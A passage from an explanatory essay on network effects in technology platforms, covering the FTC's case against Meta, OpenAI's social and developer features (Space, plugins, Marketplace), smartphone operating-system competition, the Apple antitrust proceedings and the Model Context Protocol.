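There are reasons for caution about the size of these figures. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. Many of those who refused did not want to be off the app while their friends were on it, so the sample probably leaves out some of the most attached users. That would make the first row too low and the third row too negative. The researchers would carry out the campus-wide version only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of that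 at about 45% for Instagram. College students also live unusually close to their friends.

The wording of the questions alone does not explain the result, because 252 students answered the same questions about map apps and responded differently. They valued the apps even when everyone would lose them together, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. Having friends who use a map app doesn't make anyone feel left out. In this respect AI assistants resemble map apps more than TikTok. A student may feel obliged to use an assistant because classmates do, but any good assistant would relieve that pressure.

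### Whether Meta still has a monopoly

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, sued Facebook in December 2020. It argued that the company had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe in that market.

Boasberg ruled against the FTC on November 18, 2025. He first decided that the agency had to prove Meta was a monopoly at the time of the ruling, because the law lets it seek an injunction only against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. He then considered whether Meta's rivals in 2025 included TikTok and YouTube. He looked at what people did when an app became unavailable, as in Meta's 2021 outage and India's ban on TikTok, and at an experiment that paid people to use Meta's apps less.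 According to the law firm Steptoe, he concluded that people clearly use TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram.

The judge measured each company's market share by the time people spent on its apps, because most people have several of these free apps and counting users would make the companies look alike. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time. Without YouTube, it had 54%, down from 58% in 2022. Courts have rarely found a monopoly at such levels, and the ruling cites a survey of Supreme Court cases that found no monopoly with a share below 75%.

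The FTC also made an argument close to the idea of b, claiming that a core group of users wants friends' posts, cannot get them elsewhere, and puts up with more advertising as a result. Boasberg found no such pattern. Facebook's Stories, the feature with the largest share of friends' posts, carried fewer advertisements than the main feed, and a new tab that shows only friends' posts carried none. Users also did not mind advertisements much. A test group that saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook.

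This is good evidence that Meta does not charge people extra for access to their friends. It is weaker evidence that b is small, because a company can leave a network benefit unexploited to keep people on its apps for longer. Meta has also kept its members. Facebook has 240 million active users in the United States, and Meta's own executives testified that people were unlikely to abandon its apps altogether. TikTok instead took time that people had spent on Meta's apps. Similarly, most users could keep an AI assistant while taking more and more of their work elsewhere.

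The FTC has appealed, arguing mainly that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas*. Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

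### Attempts to make AI assistants social

ChatGPT reached a billion users in about 44 months, faster than any of these networks. The News in Data notes that OpenAI counts weekly users, while the social networks count monthly ones. ChatGPT grew this fast with almost no direct network effect. Someone who asks about a rash or drafts a resignation letter gains nothing from a friend's use of the same assistant, and often would not want the friend to see the conversation. OpenAI and Meta have both tried to add features for friends to use together.

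OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, first in four Asia-Pacific markets and a week later worldwide. Up to 20 people could join a conversation through a link, and ChatGPT could answer questions or help them settle on a plan. OpenAI kept each person's stored memory out of the shared conversation.

A group planning a holiday can make good use of ChatGPT's group chats. But most such groups already talk in WhatsApp or Apple's Messages, and copying a ChatGPT answer into that chat takes a few seconds. The whole group would have to switch apps for a small convenience, so network effects work against ChatGPT here. Meta has already put its assistant in WhatsApp's group chats. OpenAI's published user counts do not separate group chats from private ones, so it is hard to judge how popular group chats are.

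Sora, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, was a more ambitious attempt. It was a separate app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, and users could record their face and voice and let friends put them into scenes. This feature has a direct network effect because it is more fun with every friend who joins. People downloaded the app a million times in under five days, although it was open only to invited users in the United States and Canada.

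Interest in Sora faded quickly. The app-analytics firm Appfigures estimated that new installations fell by 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million, after a drop of about a third in December. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Users could post their Sora videos on TikTok and Instagram, where they already had an audience, so they had little need to watch or share them on Sora. The videos were also expensive to generate.

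In April 2025, Meta released the Meta AI app, which included a feed called Discover where people could publish their conversations with the assistant. Within weeks, journalists found users who had posted medical and legal questions under their own names, apparently without realizing that others could see them. OpenAI had a similar problem that summer and removed an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations. Meta replaced Discover in September 2025 with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and in early 2026 it was testing Vibes as a separate app.

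Meta AI reached a billion monthly users within 20 months, by Meta's count, because the company had built it into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, not because users attracted other users. Such counts can include people who barely use the product, as Google+'s did. A WhatsApp user who asks Meta AI a question also doesn't benefit from a friend having asked one.

### Space, a shared workspace

People at work have better reasons than friends do to share what an assistant produces. OpenAI launched Space in September 2026 and also announced that ChatGPT was coming to the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). In Space, colleagues and their agents edit the same documents, called Pages, and can add charts, files and comments. OpenAI hopes to end the routine in which people draft something in ChatGPT, paste it into a document,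 collect their colleagues' comments and then go back to ChatGPT for another round (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*).

OpenAI first offered Space to business customers and subscribers to its more expensive plans. It extended Space to the cheaper Plus plan on November 20 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*). Most ChatGPT users do not pay for it. In February 2026, OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users.

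The entrepreneur Dan Shipper tested Space before its launch and used it to write his review, *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026). He found it an easy replacement for his previous document editor. One advantage was speed. When an agent edits a Google document through a web browser, its changes appear slowly because Google did not design the program for agents. In Space they appear without the delay, and a user can call on the agent from inside the document.

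Space gives ChatGPT its most plausible direct network effect so far. A worker benefits when colleagues use it, and the benefit comes mostly from small groups who deal with each other every day, as it did on Facebook's early campuses. One manager can also move a whole team at once, so nobody has to join before their colleagues. OpenAI could sign up a team of eight even if nobody else at the company used Space.

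These teams already share their files in programs such as Google Docs and Microsoft Word, which have their own network effects and whose owners have their own assistants, Gemini and Copilot. Space has to be enough better to justify the trouble of switching. Its speed with agents may not be enough for long, since Google and Microsoft can redesign their programs too. If teams can easily export Pages as Word files, Space's network effect becomes weaker because outsiders can work with the files without Space, but if they can't, they have more reason to hesitate before starting.

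Putting ChatGPT into Slack and Teams also works against OpenAI building a network of its own. The assistant becomes more useful because it can join conversations people are already having, but those people remain on Slack's or Microsoft's network. A company could switch from ChatGPT to Claude and keep all of those connections. Reports from the first two months cover what Space does and who can use it, but it is too early to tell whether teams that adopt it stay.

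### When agents deal with each other

Agents could in principle create a direct network effect without any social features. An agent might arrange a dinner by comparing calendars with the other guests' agents, or bargain over a used car with the seller's agent. If each agent could deal only with others from the same company, people would want the assistant their friends and trading partners had.

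Suppose a person makes ten such arrangements a month, each of which saves $1 worth of time if both sides have compatible agents. If this person's contacts are like the users in Zou's survey, 58% of whom mainly use ChatGPT and 25% Gemini, ChatGPT could handle 5.8 of the ten arrangements and Gemini 2.5. ChatGPT's b against Gemini would then be $3.30 a month, which is modest but would grow as people delegated more to their agents. If a common standard let any two agents handle seven of the ten, b would fall to 99 cents. If the standard covered all ten, b would be zero.

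In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets one AI agent describe what it can do and another send it a task and follow its progress. More than 50 companies supported it at launch, and Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, that June. Google had fewer assistant users than OpenAI at the time, so its decision to publish a shared protocol fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that smaller companies tend to favor compatibility.

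Agents may hardly need a special protocol, because they can read and write ordinary language. Shipper's agent, one of the always-on agents that OpenAI calls Dots, sorted his email and Slack messages. When he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not yet read. The sender did not need any agent. As long as agents can work through email, their users don't need to be on the same company's network.

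A company can stop supporting an open protocol, however. Google's chat service, Google Talk, used an open standard called XMPP and from 2006 exchanged messages with other companies' servers. In 2013 Google moved its users to Hangouts, which did not exchange messages with those servers. The leading provider of AI agents could do the same once its users depended on it, or could support the open protocol for simple requests and keep the best features for its own customers. Email has stayed open for more than forty years, partly because no provider has been large enough to leave it without cutting its users off from most of the people they write to.

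The number of agents on a network is also a poor guide to its value. Moltbook, a message board where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in January 2026 and soon listed 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind them. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and a copy adds value to the network only if it acts for another person or business with something to offer.

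A company would gain more from controlling how agents identify and trust each other than from controlling the messages between them. Before an agent pays a deposit to a stranger's agent, it needs a way to check whom the other agent represents, whether that person has kept earlier promises, and who will refund the money if something goes wrong. Payment card companies answer similar questions for shoppers and shops, and they have strong network effects even though anybody can make a card reader. If OpenAI or Google kept the only widely accepted record of which agents were reliable, each new user would make the record more useful to the others, and a rival could not reproduce it by adopting the same protocol.

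## How apps and users attract each other: the smartphone

A smartphone connects its owner with app developers, much as a payment card connects shoppers with shops. Each phone has an operating system, the basic software that runs it, and an app written for one system won't normally run on another. Apple's iPhone runs iOS, and nearly all other phones run Google's Android.

*Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a strong cross-side network effect between phone owners and app developers.

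### How the loop works

Suppose it costs $100,000 a year to adapt and maintain an app for one more phone operating system, and the app earns $1 a year from each person who installs it. An app that a fifth of users install covers its cost once the system has 500,000 users, while an app that only 2% install needs five million. A new system can therefore attract the most popular apps fairly early, but a small bank or a local bus company waits until it has many more users. As the number of users grows, more apps become worth writing, and those apps make the phone acceptable to more people.

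A few missing apps can put off a lot of buyers. If a phone has 95% of the apps people want, someone who relies on 20 apps has only a 36% chance of finding all of them on it, assuming the missing apps are random.

The iPhone attracted its first buyers without this loop. When Apple began selling it in June 2007, it came with Apple's own programs, and Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told outside developers to write web pages for it instead of apps. About six million people bought that model. Apple opened the App Store in July 2008 with about 500 apps, and users downloaded ten million apps the first weekend. By November 2009 the store had more than 100,000 apps. Developers kept 70% of what they charged, and Apple handled payment and delivery.

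Other phones had far more owners at the time. *Appendix A: Market Outcomes* (CMA, 2025) uses estimates from the web-traffic firm Statcounter to put Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, at 35% of smartphones in use worldwide in 2009. That lead gave Nokia little protection. Installing an app on a Symbian phone was awkward, so few owners had apps they would miss, and b, the value of the incumbent's network to a user, was small. Most people who would buy a smartphone in the next five years also did not own one yet, so they had nothing to give up.

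### Android and the phone makers

Google bought a small company called Android in 2005 and gave its operating system to phone manufacturers for free. In November 2007 it announced an alliance of 34 companies that would support Android, and it offered developers $10 million in prizes for apps before any Android phone was on sale. The first Android phone, made by HTC, came out in October 2008. Samsung, Motorola, LG and many others followed with phones priced well below the iPhone. Mobile carriers also helped. In the United States only AT&T sold the iPhone until February 2011, so the other carriers needed a different phone to promote.

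All these phones shared the same apps. A developer who wrote an Android app for an HTC phone could also sell it to Samsung's customers, so every manufacturer's sales made the others' phones more attractive. Android became the most widely used system worldwide in 2012, with 27% of smartphones in use, and reached 64% in 2015. By autumn 2012, Apple's and Google's stores each had about 700,000 apps.

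Android is free, but the CMA explains that manufacturers must keep their phones compatible with Google's version to use the Android brand. Those that change the system too much also lose access to Google's own apps, including the Play Store, where most Android owners get the rest of their apps. Amazon used a modified version of Android for its Fire Phone, which went on sale in the UK in September 2014 with few apps and none from Google. Amazon withdrew the phone a year later.

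The table gives Statcounter's estimates of each system's share of smartphones in use. Statcounter counts visits to a sample of websites that may not be representative, so small differences mean little.

| System | UK | Worldwide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 16% in 2009 | 35% in 2009 | Last phone in 2012 |
| BlackBerry | 37% in 2011 | 17% in 2010 | Support ended in 2022 |
| Samsung's own system | Under 5% | 6% in 2012 | Last phone in 2017 |
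| Windows | 3% from 2013 to 2016 | Under 5% | Support ended in 2019 |
| Android | 51% in 2024 | 69–75% since 2016 | Still on sale |
| iOS | 40–52% since 2009 | 19–34% since 2009 | Still on sale |

### Why BlackBerry and Windows Phone failed

BlackBerry phones, made by the Canadian company Research In Motion, were popular for their keyboards and for BlackBerry Messenger, a free messaging service that only BlackBerry owners could use. Messenger had a direct network effect, and many British teenagers bought a BlackBerry because their friends had one. WhatsApp then offered free messages between different makes of phone, so friends could keep messaging each other whichever phones they bought next. The company did not release Messenger for iPhones and Android phones until October 2013, when BlackBerry's market share was already collapsing.

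BlackBerry also tried to attract more apps. It launched a new operating system in January 2013 with about 70,000 apps, when Apple's store had 775,000. It promised to top up first-year income to $10,000 for developers whose apps met its standards and earned at least $1,000. BlackBerry's worldwide smartphone share fell to 1% by 2015.

Microsoft spent heavily on Windows Phone, which went on sale in October 2010, when the App Store had about 300,000 apps and Android's store about 100,000. Microsoft agreed in 2011 to pay Nokia about $1 billion a year to adopt the system, and bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. It paid some companies, including the location-sharing service Foursquare, to make Windows Phone versions of their apps, and wrote others itself, including the Facebook app. In 2013 it offered American developers $100 for each new app, up to $2,000 per developer.

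The number of Windows Phone apps grew to more than 300,000 by August 2014, but Apple and Google each had over a million. Popular new apps also came late or not at all. Instagram arrived in November 2013, three years after its iPhone version, and Snapchat never did. Google saw no reason to write its apps for so few people, and it blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft had made. Microsoft also hurt its own chances in 2012, when owners of its first Windows Phones could not upgrade to the new version.

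Paying developers to make apps failed mainly because the payment covers an app's first version, while the app needs updates for years. After that, the developer has to decide whether the system's users are worth the continuing cost. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive who had led Windows Phone, wrote in October 2017 that the company had paid developers and written apps for them, but that there were too few users for most companies to invest.

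Google's $10 million in prizes may have worked better because Google offered them before most people had bought a smartphone, and when manufacturers were about to bring in users. By the time Microsoft started, more and more of its potential customers already used apps they would have had to give up. Microsoft, Samsung and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, all told the CMA that they failed because they could not attract enough app developers.

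A third system has succeeded in China. Huawei lost access to Google's apps in 2019 because of US trade restrictions, which badly damaged its sales in Europe. But Google's store does not operate in China, so Huawei's customers there lost little. Huawei's own system, HarmonyOS, at first also ran Android apps, and the research firm Counterpoint estimated that it ran on 17% of smartphones sold in China in early 2024, slightly more than the iPhone's share. Huawei released a version that no longer ran Android apps only after that, in October 2024. Excel similarly overtook Lotus by opening Lotus files.

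Web pages also weaken the loop, because a developer writes a page once and it works on any phone with a browser. Services for AI assistants could develop like apps or like web pages.

### How to price for two groups

Microsoft's payments to developers had a sound basis in economics. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, wrote that platforms must "get both sides of the market on board", and modeled how they divide their charges between the two groups. Schmalensee (2015), in *An Instant Classic*, counted this analysis among Tirole's most important contributions. In a 2006 article, *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Mark Armstrong gave a simple rule for what a platform should charge users:

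price to a user = cost of serving the user − benefit the user brings to developers + markup

Suppose a user costs $10 to serve and brings 1 cent of benefit to each of 1,000 developers. When the user joins, the platform can raise each developer's fee by 1 cent without making any of them worse off. This brings in $10, which covers the cost of serving the user, so the price before the markup is zero. With 3,000 developers, that price would be −$20, and the platform could afford to pay people to join.

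A platform can add only a small markup if many users would leave over a small price increase. Apple can add a large one because its customers are loyal. Google charges manufacturers nothing for Android and earns money from advertising and app sales instead.

The same rule applies to developers. Suppose an app costs the platform $1,000 to check and distribute, and is worth 5 cents to each of two million owners. The total benefit is $100,000, so the platform could pay the developer up to $99,000 and still break even. With only 50,000 owners, the benefit would be $2,500 and the platform could pay at most $1,500. A small platform that pays more is betting that it will gain enough owners to justify the payment, which Microsoft failed to do.

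### Why two systems survived

Arthur's model of competing technologies showed that two can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off. This happens with apps, because once a system has almost every app that people want, more owners bring few additional apps. Both iOS and Android passed that point in the early 2010s, and their differences in price and design were then enough to keep each attractive to many people.

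Developers kept both Apple's and Google's systems going by writing apps for each. For a company with a popular app, a second version costs little compared with the revenue from half the market. Of the 25 most popular free apps in Apple's store in February 2025, 24 were also in Google's. All but one of the 55 app developers that gave evidence to the CMA distributed through both stores.

Most people, by contrast, own one phone. Armstrong called this combination a "competitive bottleneck". When one group uses a single platform and the other uses them all, each platform has a monopoly over access to its own users. Developers cannot get better terms from Apple or Google by threatening to leave for the other's store, because leaving either store means losing its users.

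Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store in August 2020 after the game's maker, Epic Games, added its own payment method to the iPhone app. Epic told a court that 116 million people had registered to play on Apple devices and that 63% of them played nowhere else. Fortnite did not return to the American App Store until May 2025, and there was no visible rush from iPhones to Android in the meantime.

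Apple's fees are consistent with this lack of pressure. As of October 2025, Apple still charged its original 30% on most sales of digital goods inside apps. It had introduced lower rates for small developers and long-running subscriptions, but the average commission hardly changed after 2021. One large developer told the CMA that it would stay even if Apple raised its commission by 5–10%. However, just under 90% of App Store developers pay no commission because they earn nothing through Apple's payment system, and many of them rely on advertising. Apple collects commission from the businesses that make the most from its users, and the other developers' apps help it sell iPhones.

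In Armstrong's theory, platforms that compete hard for users pass much of this money on to them, for example as cheaper or better phones. Apple argues that it does compete hard, and that 30% is a common rate among app and video game stores. The CMA replied that those stores may not face much competition either. It also noted that Apple has made high profits for at least ten years, which would be difficult if competition for users forced it to pass the money on.

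In October 2025, the CMA gave Apple a special legal status that lets the regulator impose rules on the company. The CMA's page tracking this work, *Apple's mobile platform*, lists commitments Apple made in April 2026 on how it reviews and ranks apps. The CMA has since consulted on rules about directing customers to other ways to pay, and on access to the iPhone's contactless chip, which rival payment apps need. These measures may improve developers' terms, but developers would still need to reach iPhone owners.

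### What holds an individual owner

The app loop explains why a third system struggles, but not why iPhone owners stay with Apple. Android has nearly all the same apps, so apps contribute very little to b. In the CMA's survey, only 14% of people who had changed systems gave the range of apps as a reason, and 2% called it the most important reason.

The research firm Accent carried out that survey in March and April 2025, by sending letters to nearly 35,000 random British addresses, after a small pilot. Accent's *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025) covers 2,851 people who had chosen their own smartphone. About one letter in 13 produced an interview, which is low but above the 5% at which the CMA becomes cautious. These were the results for the last time each person replaced a phone:

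| | Previously had an iPhone | Previously had an Android phone |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system | 4% | 14% |
| Considered it but stayed | 11% | 10% |
| Did not consider it | 85% | 76% |

These are the CMA's figures. Accent's own report gives 13% for Android owners who switched. If the CMA's rates held for three purchases in a row, 88% of iPhone owners and 64% of Android owners would stay throughout, or for 12 years if they bought a new phone every four years.

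Price matters a great deal to the few who leave. Among people replacing an iPhone, 14% of those who spent £300 or less on their new phone switched to Android, compared with 2% of those who bought an expensive phone. People who leave Android tend to be moving to a more expensive phone, and 20% of Android owners who bought an expensive phone chose an iPhone.

Several things other than apps hold iPhone owners:

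- **Accessories.** Four in five iPhone owners have at least one other Apple device. An Apple Watch works only with an iPhone, so a $400 watch adds about $8 a month to s, the switching cost, for someone who expects to keep a new phone for four years.
- **Data and purchases.** Moving photos and messages is a chore, and a paid app may have to be bought again on the other system. Among iPhone owners who considered leaving but stayed, the most common main reason was fear of losing data, at 17%.
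- **Family and friends.** Of the people who moved from Android to the iPhone, 16% did so mainly because friends or family had one. This is a direct network effect, like Facebook's.
- **Habit.** People know where everything is on their present phone, and many choose the next model without looking at alternatives.

Only the family effect depends on who else has an iPhone. It is probably stronger in the United States than the survey suggests, because British people mostly use WhatsApp, which works the same way on all phones, while many Americans use Apple's Messages, which treats iPhones differently from other phones. In spring 2025, 88% of the American teenagers surveyed by the investment bank Piper Sandler owned an iPhone.

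Apple attributes its customers' loyalty to satisfaction. Half of the iPhone owners who stayed said they were happy with the brand or preferred it. Apple also cited a survey by the research firm Kantar, in which people who switched systems gained about as much satisfaction from their new phone as people who upgraded within the same system. Apple argued that if people were trapped, those who left should be much happier.

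That argument has a weakness, because the people who switch are likely to be those who find it easiest. Their experience is weak evidence about owners with a watch, a tablet and ten years of photos. In Accent's survey, 37% of iPhone owners who had never considered leaving gave a barrier to switching as their main reason, compared with 15% of the equivalent Android owners. The CMA also pointed out that satisfaction and barriers can operate together.

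People seem to overestimate the difficulty of changing phone systems. A quarter of those who stayed mentioned their linked devices, but only 6% of those who changed had trouble reconnecting theirs. Of those who changed, 35% had difficulty with at least one step, and three quarters had help. Apple and Google are jointly developing a new tool for moving data between their systems, which could reduce these difficulties but would not help with a linked watch or family members on the old system.

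### The US case against Apple

The US Department of Justice and more than a dozen states sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in smartphones, particularly expensive ones. The department put Apple's share of US revenue from expensive smartphones at more than 70%. According to *Apple and DOJ in Early Settlement Talks Over iPhone Antitrust Case* (Park, 2026), the main claim is that Apple uses its control of the iPhone to lock users in and exclude competitors, especially by limiting what rival apps and devices can do.

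The complaint covers five kinds of product: messaging apps, smartwatches, digital wallets, games streamed over the internet, and "super apps" that contain many small programs. Each could work the same way on any phone, which would make iPhone owners less dependent on Apple. For example, if a Samsung watch worked as well with an iPhone as Apple's does, its owner could later buy an Android phone and keep the watch. The complaint quotes a 2013 message in which Apple's head of software wrote that offering iMessage on Android would remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their children Android phones.

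Apple immediately responded that the government was trying to turn the iPhone into Android (Miller, 2024, *DOJ lawsuit is an attempt to turn the iPhone into Android*). It argues that tight control makes the iPhone private, secure and easy to use, and that customers can and do choose other phones. By May 2024 it was asking the court to dismiss the case (Hall, 2024, *Apple questions validity of DOJ antitrust lawsuit in bid to dismiss case*), but Judge Julien Neals refused in June 2025. In its answer a month later, Apple said the suit "threatens the very principles that set iPhone apart" (Miller, 2025, *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit*).

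Both sides have a point, since the same design can make a watch pleasant to use and an iPhone hard to leave. The court would have to decide whether Apple's restrictions went further than quality and security required. A government victory would mostly reduce s and the part of b that comes from friends and family. It would make moving between iOS and Android easier, but a third system would still need developers.

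Apple and the US Justice Department were in early talks to settle their antitrust case, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in July 2026 (*Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case*, 2026). Apple had made several offers that year, according to The Irish Times (*Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case*, 2026). Epic feared a settlement that would not change how Apple runs its store (AppleInsider, *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple*, 2026).

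In the Justice Department's antitrust suit against Apple, a retired judge allowed the company to demand documents from 14 federal agencies (Law360's *Apple Can Subpoena 14 Fed. Agencies In Antitrust Suit*). By late October 2026, the case had not settled or gone to trial, and the two sides were at an impasse over whether Apple had to hand over documents from the previous year (AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026)).

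## Apps and developers inside AI assistants

If developers wrote their best software for one AI assistant, and people chose it for that software, that assistant would have the kind of network effect that protects the iPhone and Android. OpenAI has tried to build one in ChatGPT four times since 2023. The first three attempts disappointed many of the developers who took part, and the fourth began on September 29, 2026.

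### Plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023 with about a dozen partners, including Expedia, Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. A plugin described a company's online service and listed the requests ChatGPT could send to it. Someone could ask for a table for four on Friday, and ChatGPT would query OpenTable and reply with a link to finish the booking. But it was easier to use OpenTable's own app, because plugins required a paid subscription and users had to visit a separate plugin store and switch on up to three plugins before starting a conversation.

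Raza Habib, the head of an AI startup, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023. Habib wrote that Altman did not think plugins had found a market, apart from the web-browsing one. By Habib's account, Altman suspected that companies wanted ChatGPT inside their apps, not their apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024.

By then it had moved on to GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could customize by writing instructions and adding files, without programming. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, people had made about three million of them. OpenAI promised to pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. But four months after Altman announced the store, some developers were disappointed by how few customers it had brought them, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI's Chatbot App Store Is Off to a Slow Start*.

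Many GPTs amounted to a page of instructions that users could have typed themselves, and a competitor could copy a successful one in an afternoon. They were also separate from ordinary conversations. MarTech's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT into an app platform* identifies the main change in OpenAI's next attempt as bringing other companies' software into ChatGPT's own replies.

### Apps in the conversation

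OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT in October 2025 with seven partners. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions buying a home and gets a suggestion to open Zillow, the property site, which then shows listings on a map inside the chat. Users could also call an app by name, for instance to ask Spotify for a playlist. In December, OpenAI invited all developers to submit apps and added an app directory, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

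ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when it introduced apps, over a hundred times the number of people who had bought the original iPhone when the App Store opened. But the App Store grew far faster, passing 100,000 apps within 16 months, while ChatGPT had just over 300 after six months. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not accept outside submissions until December. However, the app makers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) also described a slow start.

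PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* reports developers' complaints. Users had trouble finding the apps, and the apps sent developers little traffic. OpenAI approved apps slowly and gave some developers little data on how people used them. Some partners deliberately left features out of their apps so that customers would still come to them to pay. OpenAI replied that it was still early in building the system.

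Developers of early iPhone apps had an advantage that developers of ChatGPT apps lack. In 2008, an iPhone owner who wanted a game that used the touchscreen had nowhere else to get one. Someone who wants Spotify today already has it on their phone. A company's app inside ChatGPT has to be better than its phone app, and the company has little reason to make it so.

### The design of September 2026

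In June 2026 OpenAI was rebuilding ChatGPT as a "superapp" that combines agents, coding tools and outside apps, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). OpenAI later launched products for developers at DevDay, its annual conference, along with persistent agents called dots.

OpenAI has brought back the word "plugin" for something much more capable than its 2023 plugins. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) lists what developers can add with the new plugin extensions, including an entry in ChatGPT's sidebar, a panel where the user works while talking to ChatGPT, and a viewer for the developer's own file types. An architect, for example, might keep a floor plan open in the panel and ask ChatGPT to widen the doors. Plugins can also start work when the user is away. If a colleague adds a task to a project board, ChatGPT can read the linked documents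 and draft a plan.

OpenAI is also changing how it ranks plugins and suggests them during conversations, which addresses the complaint that the apps were hard to find. Users still choose which plugins to use and approve each one's access. These suggestions could become very valuable. If someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon and ChatGPT offers Booking.com's plugin, Expedia may lose the sale without the user comparing the two. Companies pay a great deal for a similar position in Google's search results.

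Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans can also use their subscription in other companies' products. *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026) reports 16 partners, including the note-taking program Notion and the coding agent Devin. Normally, a company that puts AI into its product pays for each use of the model and recovers the cost from its customers. Suppose a note-taking app charges $10 a month and spends $6 of it on AI for a heavy user. If that user signs in with ChatGPT, their AI use counts against their ChatGPT plan, so the app could charge $4 and earn the same.

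This is the nearest OpenAI has come to a true cross-side network effect. More subscribers give developers a reason to accept ChatGPT plans, and each additional app that accepts them makes a plan worth more. A user with three apps like the one above would pay $18 a month more for them after cancelling ChatGPT, nearly as much as a $20 subscription. That amount would be part of b, the network value that a user gives up by leaving. It would disappear if the same apps also accepted a Claude or Gemini subscription, and it is smaller for heavy users, because AI work in other apps uses up an allowance they need in ChatGPT. Most ChatGPT users have no subscription to use in other apps.

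The last piece is OpenAI Marketplace, where more than 30 companies, including Adobe, Salesforce and the legal software firm Harvey, offer their products to businesses. Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with OpenAI over the year. As Shipper explains, eligible customers can now use part of that commitment to buy partners' software. A company that has committed $1 million but expects to use only $800,000 could put some of the rest toward Adobe's products. Partners gain access to budgets that customers have already approved, and customers can promise OpenAI more with less risk. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Marketplace*, the person hired will be responsible for the number of suppliers, customer demand and transaction volume, the quantities that matter in a cross-side loop.

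### How developers earn money

Apple's App Store gave developers a share of sales from its first day. OpenAI has offered nothing comparable. In October 2025 it said it would later give details on how developers could earn money. In December it let them link to their own websites to sell physical goods and said it was exploring other options. According to 張, TechCrunch noted after DevDay that OpenAI had announced no billing or revenue sharing like that of the phone app stores.

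Marketplace is a partial exception, since customers pay for partners' products through their OpenAI contracts. But it serves large buyers and established software companies. Unlike a student selling an iPhone app in 2008, a student who writes a plugin has no simple way to sell it to ChatGPT's users for $2.

This affects who builds for ChatGPT. A company such as Spotify, which already has paying subscribers, can treat its plugin as marketing, but a new developer with no customers elsewhere has to find another source of income. The iPhone's early growth owed a lot to new developers, many of whose apps existed nowhere else. OpenAI is also forgoing commissions, which fits the theory that a two-sided platform short of developers should charge them little or even pay them. So far it subsidizes them mainly by letting its subscribers use their own AI allowance in developers' apps.

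### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "shared surface" where people and agents work together and developers can launch products directly to 1.2 billion weekly users. The argument is that the audience will attract developers, whose products will give users more reasons to stay.

ChatGPT's audience is large enough for developers. If one user in a thousand adopted a plugin, the plugin would have 1.2 million users. OpenAI can also avoid the problem that ruined Windows Phone, which had too few users to justify the cost of building an app. ChatGPT was useful before it had any plugins, as the iPhone was before the App Store, so OpenAI can keep improving its developer program without losing users.

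According to 張, a dot can already connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. That number is weak evidence of loyalty, because many of the connections may go unused, and most of the companies behind them could offer the same connection to Claude or Gemini. Whether they do depends largely on the technical standard they all share.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside software and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month. Anthropic later handed control to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

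An airline that wants assistants to search its flights can run a small program called an MCP server. When a user connects the server, the assistant requests a list of its tools. The list might include a flight search, with a description in ordinary language and a note that it needs two cities and a date. When the user asks for a flight to Rome on Tuesday, the assistant's model picks that tool and fills in the details, the server runs the search, and the model turns the results into a reply. The process is the same whichever company made the model.

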